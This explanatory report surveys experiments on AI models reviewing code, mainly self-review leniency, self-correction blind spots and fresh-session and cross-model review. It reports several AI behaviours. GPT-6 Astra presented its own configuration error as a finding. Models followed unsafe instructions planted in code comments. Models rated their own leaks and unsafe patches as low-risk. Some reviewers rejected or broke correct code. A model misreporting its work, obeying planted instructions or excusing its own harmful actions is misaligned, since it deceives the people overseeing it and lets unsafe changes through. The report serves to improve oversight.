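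The judges in these experiments are now old. Epoch AI, a research group, gives much newer models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against the standard it sets for employees. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met about 65% of the requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

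In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, and that in research tasks models preferred their own output to better human work. These tasks are closer to professional work than multiple-choice questions are. However, research tasks rarely have a single right answer, and Epoch judged quality by its own standard, which may favour the way its staff work. The models could also prefer model-written text in general. One could test this by offering each model the same human work alongside another model's output that is as weak as its own.

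### From choosing between two outputs to approving one change

A reviewer usually has to accept or reject a single change, so the preference rates from these experiments don't measure how often a reviewer would approve a bad one. In the example from Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 scores its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2. If approval required a score of 4, both would fail, and the preference would make no difference. If it required 2.5, only GPT-4's own summary would pass. If it required 1.5, both would pass, even if both were bad.

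Suppose an unbiased reviewer would give a change a score of *s*, a model adds *d* to the score when the work is its own, and a change needs a score of *t* to pass. Self-preference turns a rejection into an approval only when *s* is below *t* and *s* + *d* is at least *t*, so it matters most for borderline changes. A reviewer that is too generous to everyone's work may show no self-preference and still have a high miss rate.

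Reviewing a single change can also be harder than choosing between two. If one version of the cache key includes the company's identifier and the other doesn't, the difference points to the possible fault. A reviewer who sees only the faulty version has to notice that something is missing. The comparison experiments could therefore overstate how well models would find their own faults in an ordinary review.

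They also show why a reviewer's average accuracy can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right answer in 92% of Chen's mathematics comparisons, but it had solved most of those problems itself. A bad change is one that its author got wrong, and when Qwen2.5-72B had got a problem wrong, it usually still chose its own answer. To estimate how often self-review misses bad changes, a team would need to collect changes by the model that later proved bad, mix them with good ones, and count how many of the bad ones the model accepts.

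## Does a model judge a change more leniently when it has just written it?

Models often rate a change more favourably in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one, even when the text is identical. Khullar and colleagues call this leniency self-attribution bias. The experiments below keep the text fixed and vary only how the model receives it, unlike comparisons of work by different authors.

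### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate patches (proposed changes to code) and other actions in three formats:

- **Same reply.** The model writes the patch and rates it in one message.
- **Later turn.** The patch stands in the conversation as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **New context.** The patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation.

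Two of the four main datasets involve code. In one, models fixed issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and rated how correct their patches were. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. In the other, the researchers planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes but contained unsafe instructions, such as to use an insecure method of running commands. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions. The other two datasets cover agents that use a computer or handle a company's email, where a bad action could be falling for a scam or leaking a confidential document.

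For the bug fixes, the main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it ranked about one pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order. Its AUROC was 0.92 (about eight pairs in 100) when it rated them in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it rated them in the same reply.

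The AUROC dropped because GPT-5's ratings of faulty patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. If it had added two points to every rating, the order of the patches, and so the AUROC, would have stayed the same. Suppose a faulty patch gets 4 in a new context and a working one gets 8. If the faulty patch gains five points and the working one gains one, both end up at 9, and no approval threshold can separate them.

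A uniform rise in ratings would still matter to a team that uses a fixed approval threshold, as with self-preference. The team therefore needs to know both the AUROC and how much the ratings rose.

In one setting, a reviewer was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction if the patch appeared as its own work rather than in a new context. All these patches were unsafe, so every approval was a mistake. Because an approval rate cannot exceed 100%, the reviewer must have approved at most 20% of them in a new context. It could therefore recognise most of them as unsafe there.

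Some of that rise may come from the planted comment, which the model can still see when it writes and rates a patch in one reply. The comment may influence the rating just as it influenced the patch. A team would want to avoid this too, but it isn't leniency towards the model's own work.

In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of the same disclosure of a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but as 0 when it had just made the disclosure. Reversals in the other direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

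The bias appeared in every model tested, though not in every combination of model and task. The tasks were simpler than real agent work. Khullar and colleagues did not test sessions with many turns, or sessions where software replaces the early conversation with a summary, so the size of the effect in those sessions is unknown.

### A stated author matters less than the place in the conversation

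Telling a model that it wrote the code did very little to make it more lenient. Khullar and colleagues put the same insecure patches in a user's message and varied only the stated author (the model itself, another model, or nobody). For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the model rated a patch that it had just written, with no statement about authorship.

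Removing the author's name from a pull request is therefore a weak safeguard if the model reviews the change in the same conversation in which it wrote it. Reviewing in a fresh session probably keeps most of its benefit even if the reviewer is told that the same model wrote the change.

Presenting a patch as the reviewer's own earlier message isn't enough to inflate its rating either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared as Claude's own earlier messages. Across pairs of models, the inflation occurred mainly when the reviewer had actually written the patch. The models somehow respond to the combination of having written the text and seeing it as their own message. Familiar wording can't be the whole explanation, because a model's own wording is just as familiar in a new context, where the inflation disappeared.

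This can mislead anyone who tests a reviewer before relying on it. The convenient method is to collect good and bad patches from various authors, insert them into the conversation and count the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer could score an AUROC of 0.99 on such a test but only 0.89 on patches it has just written, and the team might then set its approval threshold too low. In a realistic test, the model must write the patches during the test and rate them in the format the team will use.

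The rule has exceptions. Models also rated computer actions they had not generated as less risky when the actions were presented as their own. The results for prewritten essays are hard to interpret because the paper's text reports more leniency overall, but its ranking of models shows seven of the ten becoming stricter.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

In a related experiment, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error already in the conversation without being asked to review it. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply begins with the answer 3, which Tsui inserted, and the model can then continue. In the other version, the same wrong answer is part of the user's message.

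The test used 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. It covered trivial questions, school mathematics with inserted mistakes, and harder mathematics with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's message).

Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately. On trivial questions, it went on to reach the right final answer for 99.7% of the errors when they came from the user and 42.7% when they appeared as its own. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

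For the 14 open models, the average was 64.5%. Roughly speaking, for every 100 errors that they could fix in a user's message, they left 64 or 65 in place when the same errors appeared in their own turn. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring it down to about 7%. The average success rates show how much this helped:

| Task | Error in the model's own turn | Same error, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
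| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The word gave the models no information about the mistake, so they must already have been able to correct most of these arithmetic errors. Something about the situation kept them from doing so.

The 64.5% figure does not estimate how many bad changes a self-review would miss, because the models had not made these errors themselves and nobody asked them to check anything. A request for a review may have some of the same effect as "Wait" does here. This may also explain why Tsui found a large effect with inserted errors while Khullar and colleagues, who always asked their reviewers for a rating, found little effect with other models' patches.

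### The same false claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did ask an agent to check its reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the agent's private reasoning and kept the cases where it carried on without correcting the claim. Then they asked it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some versions they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a calculator output, or an entry in the system's memory.

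The models were much more likely to call a false claim wrong when it seemed to come from outside. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside labels produced a statistically significant rise in how often the model rejected the claim, and the largest rise was 93 percentage points. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the claim in 53% of cases when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning and in 93% when it also appeared in a user's message.

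Repeating a claim draws attention to it, so some of the rise could come from the repetition. The researchers checked this on Qwen2.5-72B, with 30 mathematics problems per version:

| Where the false claim appeared | Share of cases in which the model called it wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Once, in the model's own reasoning | 17% |
| Repeated in the model's own reasoning | 23% |
| Repeated in plain brackets | 33% |
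| Repeated in a user's message | 43% |
| Repeated in a system message with a meaningless label | 30% |
| Repeated in a system message labelled as memory | 70% |

Repetition alone did little. But the table complicates the paper's conclusion that the message's role is what matters. A system message with a meaningless label did no better than plain brackets, so the word "memory" accounted for much of the gain. The model seems to do better when it can treat the claim as a particular thing with a source and write something like "the memory is wrong about this".

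General warnings did not have this effect. When Chen, Su and colleagues told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it named the false claim in only 3% of cases. When they warned it about its arithmetic, it never named the claim. On this evidence, adding "Be critical of your own work" to a review prompt doesn't replace moving the work elsewhere.

Qwen usually reached the correct final result anyway, in 77% of cases with the claim only in its own reasoning and in 80% with the memory label. It had often recalculated the answer without mentioning the mistake. This is harmless in a mathematics problem, but a code review has to report the fault. If a reviewer works out that the cache key needs a company identifier and then approves the diff without mentioning it, customers still get the faulty key.

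These results come from small samples, and the researchers selected cases where the model had failed to correct itself. They also knew where the false claim was and could label it. In a real review, nobody knows in advance which line is wrong, so a team can put the whole diff in a user's message but can't single out the fault.

### Commitment, training and roles

One explanation is that models become committed to what they have already written. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two answers, then received advice supposedly from another model and chose again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers hid it.

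In a separate test with an obvious right answer, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model switched away from it in about three quarters of cases, so it wasn't simply copying. The visible answer wasn't persuasive in itself either, since seeing it made no significant difference when the model was told it came from another model.

That last result may differ from the finding that a stated author hardly matters because the two experiments used different settings. Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author of patches in a user's message, where there was little leniency to begin with. Kumaran and colleagues varied it where the model otherwise stuck to its own answer. Changing the stated author may remove a model's commitment more easily than it creates one. If so, telling a reviewer in the original conversation that somebody else wrote the patch might reduce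 its leniency, but neither team tried this with code.

The blind spot, at least, may also come from training data, because a model that has rarely seen an assistant correct itself has had little chance to learn how. Tsui counted words that can signal self-correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the examples that developers use to teach models to answer questions. In five common collections for ordinary models, the typical example contained none, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two collections of long reasoning, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

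Tsui tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it probably learned a habit of correction rather than new facts. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem, though the examples may also have taught the model other useful habits.

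The third explanation is that models learn different behaviour for different roles in a conversation. They get a lot of practice responding to users' messages and very little responding to their own. Tsui found some evidence of this in the activations of two small models, which differed in a similar way across tasks depending on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's own turn. When Tsui shifted Llama's activations towards the pattern for a user's message, its success rate on school mathematics with errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

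That is still far below the 65% that Llama achieved when the error really was in the user's message. "Wait" also worked without moving the activations much in this direction, so there must be at least one other way to get the model to correct errors.

The explanations based on roles and training are compatible, because a model would learn the roles in training. They explain why an error can go uncorrected in the model's own turn even if someone else put it there. But they don't explain Khullar's results on code, where a patch by GPT-5 in Claude's turn had the right role and received no special leniency. Commitment to text that the model actually produced fits that result better. This is still only a description of the behaviour, because nobody has yet shown what happens inside a model when it rates a patch it has just written.

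A model can judge its own changes too leniently without intending to let harmful work through. AI safety researchers have asked whether a model might deliberately approve harmful work by its own copies, but Khullar and colleagues found a similar outcome in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A team therefore can't rule out this kind of failure by establishing that its model has no bad intentions.

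### Why longer reasoning did not reliably help

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of its patches. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This is surprising given Tsui's results, in which models that reason at length had little or no blind spot. After errors in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with reasoning off and 84% of the time with it on.

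The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model that doubts 5 × 16 = 96 can multiply again and get an independent answer. The risk of a patch is a matter of judgment, so there may be no calculation to repeat. Extra reasoning can help the model find a fault in its decision, but it can also help the model defend that decision. For example, if the model followed an unsafe instruction because it looked like a maintainer's note, it can reason at length and conclude again that the maintainer asked for it.

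Reasoning models have also learned to backtrack while solving a problem, which is what Tsui's test measures, but rating a finished patch is a different activity. Khullar and colleagues tested the amount of reasoning on only one model and one task. Their evidence suggests that a team shouldn't count on reasoning to cancel the bias, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless. The effect of reasoning on self-preference also varied by model, so the team would have to measure its effect on this bias too.

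### What a fresh session removes and what it leaves

A fresh session removes the model's earlier commitment to the patch and the author's justification for it, and the patch no longer appears as the model's own message. Khullar and colleagues recommend a fresh session for this reason, although a follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation because the software can reuse earlier results. A fresh session can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

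Let *k* be the share of bad changes that the model would detect in a fresh session, and let *a* be the fraction of those that it still detects in the conversation where it wrote them. Moving the review to a fresh session lowers the miss rate from 1 − *ka* to 1 − *k*. If *a* is one half and the model can detect 90% of bad changes, the miss rate falls from 55% to 10%. If it can detect only 10%, the miss rate falls only from 95% to 90%, and the review catches few bad changes in either place.

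*k* can be low on hard problems. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection where a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. Another agent, which ran the same model but had not helped write the patch, then read the task, the patch and the project, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

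The reviewers were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the GPT reviewer predicted that 73% of the patches would work, but only 35% did. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, but even the top of the range for GPT, 0.70, is far below the 0.99 that GPT-5 achieved in a new context in Khullar's test. The two tests used different tasks, models and procedures, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these, but it does show that a fresh session can't be assumed to reach 0.99 on difficult changes.

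Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging correctness helped in some cases. In one task, a patch that failed had added a field to the list that a search program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would drop the field before the user saw it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

For GPT, however, this prompt lowered confidence in working and failing patches by almost the same amount, so the reviewer became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. A team could have achieved the same effect by raising the approval threshold. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more for failing patches, but the improvement in AUROC was not statistically significant.

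Tsui's data on natural mistakes support the same conclusion. When small models with seven or eight billion parameters received their own real errors in a user's message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. These figures may understate how many errors a fresh session would flag, because a reviewer can sometimes notice an error without being able to fix it. Still, they are far below the results for inserted errors, most of which the models could correct when someone else appeared to have made them.

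Direct comparisons of fresh-session and same-session review are also less encouraging than the AUROC figures. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found no significant gain from a fresh session over a single review in the original one. The case for a fresh session is therefore strongest where the model is able to recognise the fault but the original conversation makes that harder.

What the team tells the fresh session also matters. In a further test by Chen, Su and colleagues, Qwen adopted a false claim from the system's memory in 3% of cases, but in 70% when an added sentence told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. A handover note that describes the patch as already tested and asks only for a quick confirmation could bring back much of the leniency that the fresh session was meant to remove, so it is safer to pass on the requirements than the author's assurances.

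The requirements can also correct a misunderstanding that the new session would otherwise probably share with the author, such as the belief that user numbers are unique across companies.

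## Does a different model catch more than the author model?

A different model can catch faults that the author model misses, but the experiments so far give clearer support for choosing a stronger reviewer than for choosing a different one. The two effects are hard to separate because a different model is usually also a better or worse programmer than the author. When a strong model finds a fault in a weaker model's change, that may be because it doesn't share the author's blind spots or because it makes fewer mistakes in general.

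### Two models that reviewed each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. One model wrote a program. The reviewer then received the problem and the draft, and had to return either the same draft or a corrected version without running any code.

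| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

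Both improvements to GPT-5.5's drafts were statistically significant, and so was the damage GPT-5.5 did to Claude's drafts. Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5 in reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts is less certain, because it is only six programs. In an exact paired test, a net difference of six is significant at the usual 5% level only if GPT-5.5's review did not beat Claude's on any problem.

Some fixes had little to do with programming. In one case, Claude removed formatting marks around GPT-5.5's code so that the test software could read it. Xiang and colleagues did not count how many fixes were of this kind. Other edits changed the program itself. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method Claude had used to find the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed the hidden tests. From reading examples, Xiang and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when it was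 unsure, while Claude repaired one part and kept the rest, but they did not measure how often either happened.

Differences in the reviewers' ability could explain most of this pattern. Claude solved more of the problems alone, so it had more to offer as a reviewer. It also took an average of 86 seconds to write a draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and may have corrected its easier mistakes while writing, which would leave mostly hard ones for any reviewer. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten wrong drafts than Claude did.

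### Why a reviewer that rewrites can do harm

Xiang's reviewers always had to submit a program, so a bad review could turn a correct draft into a wrong one. Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad, *x* the share of bad drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *y* the share of good drafts that it breaks. After the review, the share of correct programs is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *y*) + *bx*,

which is an improvement only if *bx* is greater than (1 − *b*)*y*. With GPT-5.5's drafts, Claude fixed 79% of the bad ones, so it could have broken up to 31% of the good ones before the review did net harm. With Claude's drafts, where only 8.6% were bad and either reviewer fixed 30% of those, the limit was 2.8%.

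GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts, compared with 7% of its own. Even at the 7% rate, it would have broken about eight of Claude's correct drafts while fixing three incorrect ones, so most of the harm came from how few of Claude's drafts needed fixing.

A reviewer that can only accept or reject changes can't cause this kind of damage. Wrongly rejecting a good change wastes time, but the code still exists and the author can defend it. However, rejecting a bad change doesn't repair it.

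The 12% is also not GPT-5.5's false-rejection rate. GPT-5.5 may have rewritten many other correct drafts without breaking them, and it might have rejected those too if it had been used as a gate. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change, and only then asking for a new program.

### Separating ability from independence

The four pairings let us roughly separate the two explanations. When Claude reviewed, 210 of 232 final programs were correct, compared with 194 of 232 when GPT-5.5 did. When the author and reviewer were different models, 200 of 232 were correct, compared with 204 of 232 when they were the same model. Each model writes once and reviews once in both the different-model and same-model groups, so a general advantage in either role adds equally to both totals. By these totals, the choice of reviewer mattered, but using a different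 model did not help.

Different-model review may still have a benefit that the totals don't show. It fixed 29 of the 43 wrong drafts, against 24 for same-model review, but it broke 18 of the 189 correct ones, against nine. A different model may find more faults but also misjudge more good code that it would have written another way. These are small numbers from one pair of models, and most of the additional broken drafts come from GPT-5.5's review of Claude. Xiang and colleagues warn that their design can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the models' difference in ability.

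Better evidence that independence matters comes from outside programming. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They had models judge whether answers were correct, then measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. If 60% of all answers are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the judge and the author model came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. They also shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

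Ability alone doesn't easily explain one of these results. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. However, different authors also make different mistakes. A strong model gets only hard problems wrong, and a weaker model's errors may be easier for any reviewer to spot. The judges also didn't review code, so the gains may not be the same size in code review.

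Lu and colleagues suggest that self-review adds little for newer models because they already check their answers while writing them, leaving fewer errors for a later review to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This explanation is consistent with Claude's lack of net gain from reviewing its own contest programs.

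### What a second review adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers that reported errors instead of rewriting the work. According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Across ten review conditions and 900 sessions, reviewers listed the errors they found, and software matched their lists to the planted errors.

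Song used three measures. Precision is the share of reported errors that match a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer reports eight errors and two of them match the five planted ones, its precision is 25%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 31%. The table shows six of the conditions. Here, reviewers outside the original conversation saw only the artifact, not the request that led to it.

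| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author model, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Author model, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Author model, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

(Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

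The difference between 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a fresh one was not statistically significant. Only repeated review in the same session differed significantly from fresh-session review, and it was worse. Even GPT-5.4's higher score could be due to chance.

However, Song's test may miss the main benefit of a fresh session. Separate sessions inserted the errors after the model wrote the artifacts, so the model had not written the faulty lines in its original conversation. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias mainly when a model had actually written the patch it was judging. The same-session reviewer could also see the original request, which may have helped it.

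Song then compared pairs of reviews. Of 150 planted errors, one fresh-session review by the author model found 56 and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by the author model together found significantly fewer, at 64, or 42.7%.

Part of the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since its single review found as many errors as the author model's two reviews together. A better comparison is with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where this comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Mixing models may help, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7%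 to 58.0%, because reviewers often miss the same errors.

Song's evidence has other weaknesses too:

- Song is the only author, and part of the data comes from Song's own earlier work. An AI session transcribed the author model's reviews into files without keeping the raw output, so nobody can verify those records. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.
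- The matching software compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 reviews in the author model's first fresh-session run were in English. It may have given those reviews too little credit and so exaggerated the advantage of GPT-5.4.
- The pair of reviews behind the 56.7% was among the best available. Other combinations of runs found between 44.7% and 56.7% with two models, and between 30.0% and 42.7% with the author model alone.

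The results also differed by type of work. On code, a fresh session of the author model had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 had the higher F1, 40.7% against 24.5%. With ten artifacts of each type, this is weak evidence that author models review their own code better than a different model does, but it is a good reason not to apply the overall average to code.

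### Reviewers that reject good code

A reviewer can also find more faults by objecting to more changes. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty versions of short Python programs and asked whether each version met a written requirement. The models had to answer only yes or no under one prompt, add an explanation under a second, and add both an explanation and a fix under a third.

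The more elaborate prompts often made the reviewers reject more correct code. On the HumanEval problem set, GPT-4o's false-rejection rate rose from 26.2% with the simple prompt to 58.5% when it had to explain, and to 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. Its miss rate fell from 2.4% to zero. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 changes were bad, GPT-4o would reject two or three more bad changes with the most elaborate prompt than with the simple one, and about 423 more good ones.

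The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-rejection rate on the same problems rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Mistral Small's fell when it had to explain its verdict. When the models wrongly rejected code, they most often claimed a logic error, and in 14% of cases they added an unstated requirement. Asking a model for a fix may lead it to assume that the code is faulty.

Newer models do much better, and some of the reviews that the original experiment counted as errors were correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six recent models, added Java programs, and found that the original software had never run the tests for one of the three problem sets. After an audit of the labels, the false-rejection rate was 10.6% with the simple prompt and 16.0% with the one that asked for an explanation and a fix. Further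 checks found defects in 79 programs that the audit had passed as correct. With those labels corrected, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%, though they may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

The miss rate was about 1% with either prompt. Among 1,000 changes, 100 of them bad, the elaborate prompt would wrongly reject about 20 more good changes than the other prompt. But it also gives the programmer an explanation and a proposed repair, and 93% of the repairs to faulty programs passed the tests.

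Proposed repairs to good code are riskier. When reviewers rejected programs labelled correct in the audit, 17.5% of their edits failed the tests or did not run. The share was 28.9% among programs that still counted as correct after the further checks. This is the same danger as in Xiang's experiment, except that here a programmer can test the edit before using it.

Ability made a large difference within one model family. With the elaborate prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap between models may be even wider for hardware designs. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which Farrag names as the closest study of current models, 12 reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different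 models, or settling disagreements by simulation, rather than asking one model repeatedly.

### Changes to whole repositories

Faults in short programs are easier to find than many faults in real projects. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run code. All the patches had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The researchers also varied effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

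| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

The miss rates are far above the 1% in Farrag's experiment, partly because these patches were selected for having passed ordinary tests. The rates may also be too high, because an AI judge found that the original bug report clearly required the behaviour in the failing test for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the tested defect, and accepting the patch anyway may have been reasonable in some of these cases.

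How well a model reviews depends partly on its effort setting. Haiku at high effort accepted fewer wrong patches than Opus at low effort, for less than a fifth of the price. It also rejected five wrong patches that Opus at medium effort had accepted. If a rejection by either model had been enough to block a patch, the two together would have missed 38% of wrong patches, compared with 47% for Opus alone. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, no verdict changed, so a second review by Opus might have added little.

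This is modest evidence that even a weaker model can be a useful second reviewer. Some of Haiku's extra rejections may have been lucky, because only about three in five of its high-effort rejections of wrong patches named the defect the stricter test checked for. All three reviewers were Claude models, and Shen and colleagues did not compare them with the models that wrote the patches, so the results don't show whether another developer's model would do better.

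The information a reviewer sees can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review GPT-5.4's patches to real projects. In a set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective ones when it saw only the diff, and rejected almost none of the good ones. With an organised but unverified summary of the requirements and possible omissions, it caught 91% of the defective patches but rejected 86% of the good ones. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. The summary gave reviewers more reasons to object but didn't help them tell which objections were right. Test results were much more useful for that.

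Data from ordinary projects can't yet settle whether review tools are lenient towards code written by their own company's AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that three of four tools left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, when the same product had written the code. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, showed almost no difference. But a comment isn't necessarily a correct finding, and a few pull requests with very many comments account for much of the gap.

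### Choosing a stronger reviewer, a different one or none

A stronger reviewer is the best choice when the author model leaves many faults that the reviewer could have avoided. But a team with access to the stronger model should first consider letting it write the change. In Xiang's experiment, Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems for about 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude reviewing its drafts solved 89.7% for about 44 cents each. Paying for the stronger model as a reviewer makes more sense when the change already exists or the team has another reason to use a particular author model.

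A different model of similar ability is most promising as the second of two reviewers, especially when the likely fault is a misunderstanding that another session of the author model would share. The second reviewer should see the requirements and report faults instead of rewriting the change. A weaker model can also help, as long as its objections are specific enough to check. In the cache example, the objection "Two companies can both have a user 7" is easy to confirm even if the reviewer could not have written the fix.

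Skipping model review is sometimes better than using the reviewer available. If the author model is stronger than the reviewer and rarely wrong, a reviewer with permission to rewrite will probably break more than it fixes. Self-review can also be wasteful. When Claude reviewed its own work on contest problems, the review added 16 cents and 50 seconds per problem for no net gain. This is a reason to skip an extra opinion on that kind of task, but not to skip tests or leave a large change to a real project unreviewed.

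A team can choose between reviewers with the same test as for self-review, using good and bad changes that its author model wrote. The test should compare three pairs of reviews: two from fresh sessions of the author model, two from the strongest candidate, and one from each model. If the mixed pair misses fewer bad changes than either same-model pair, without rejecting more good ones, the team has evidence that the difference between the models is useful in itself.

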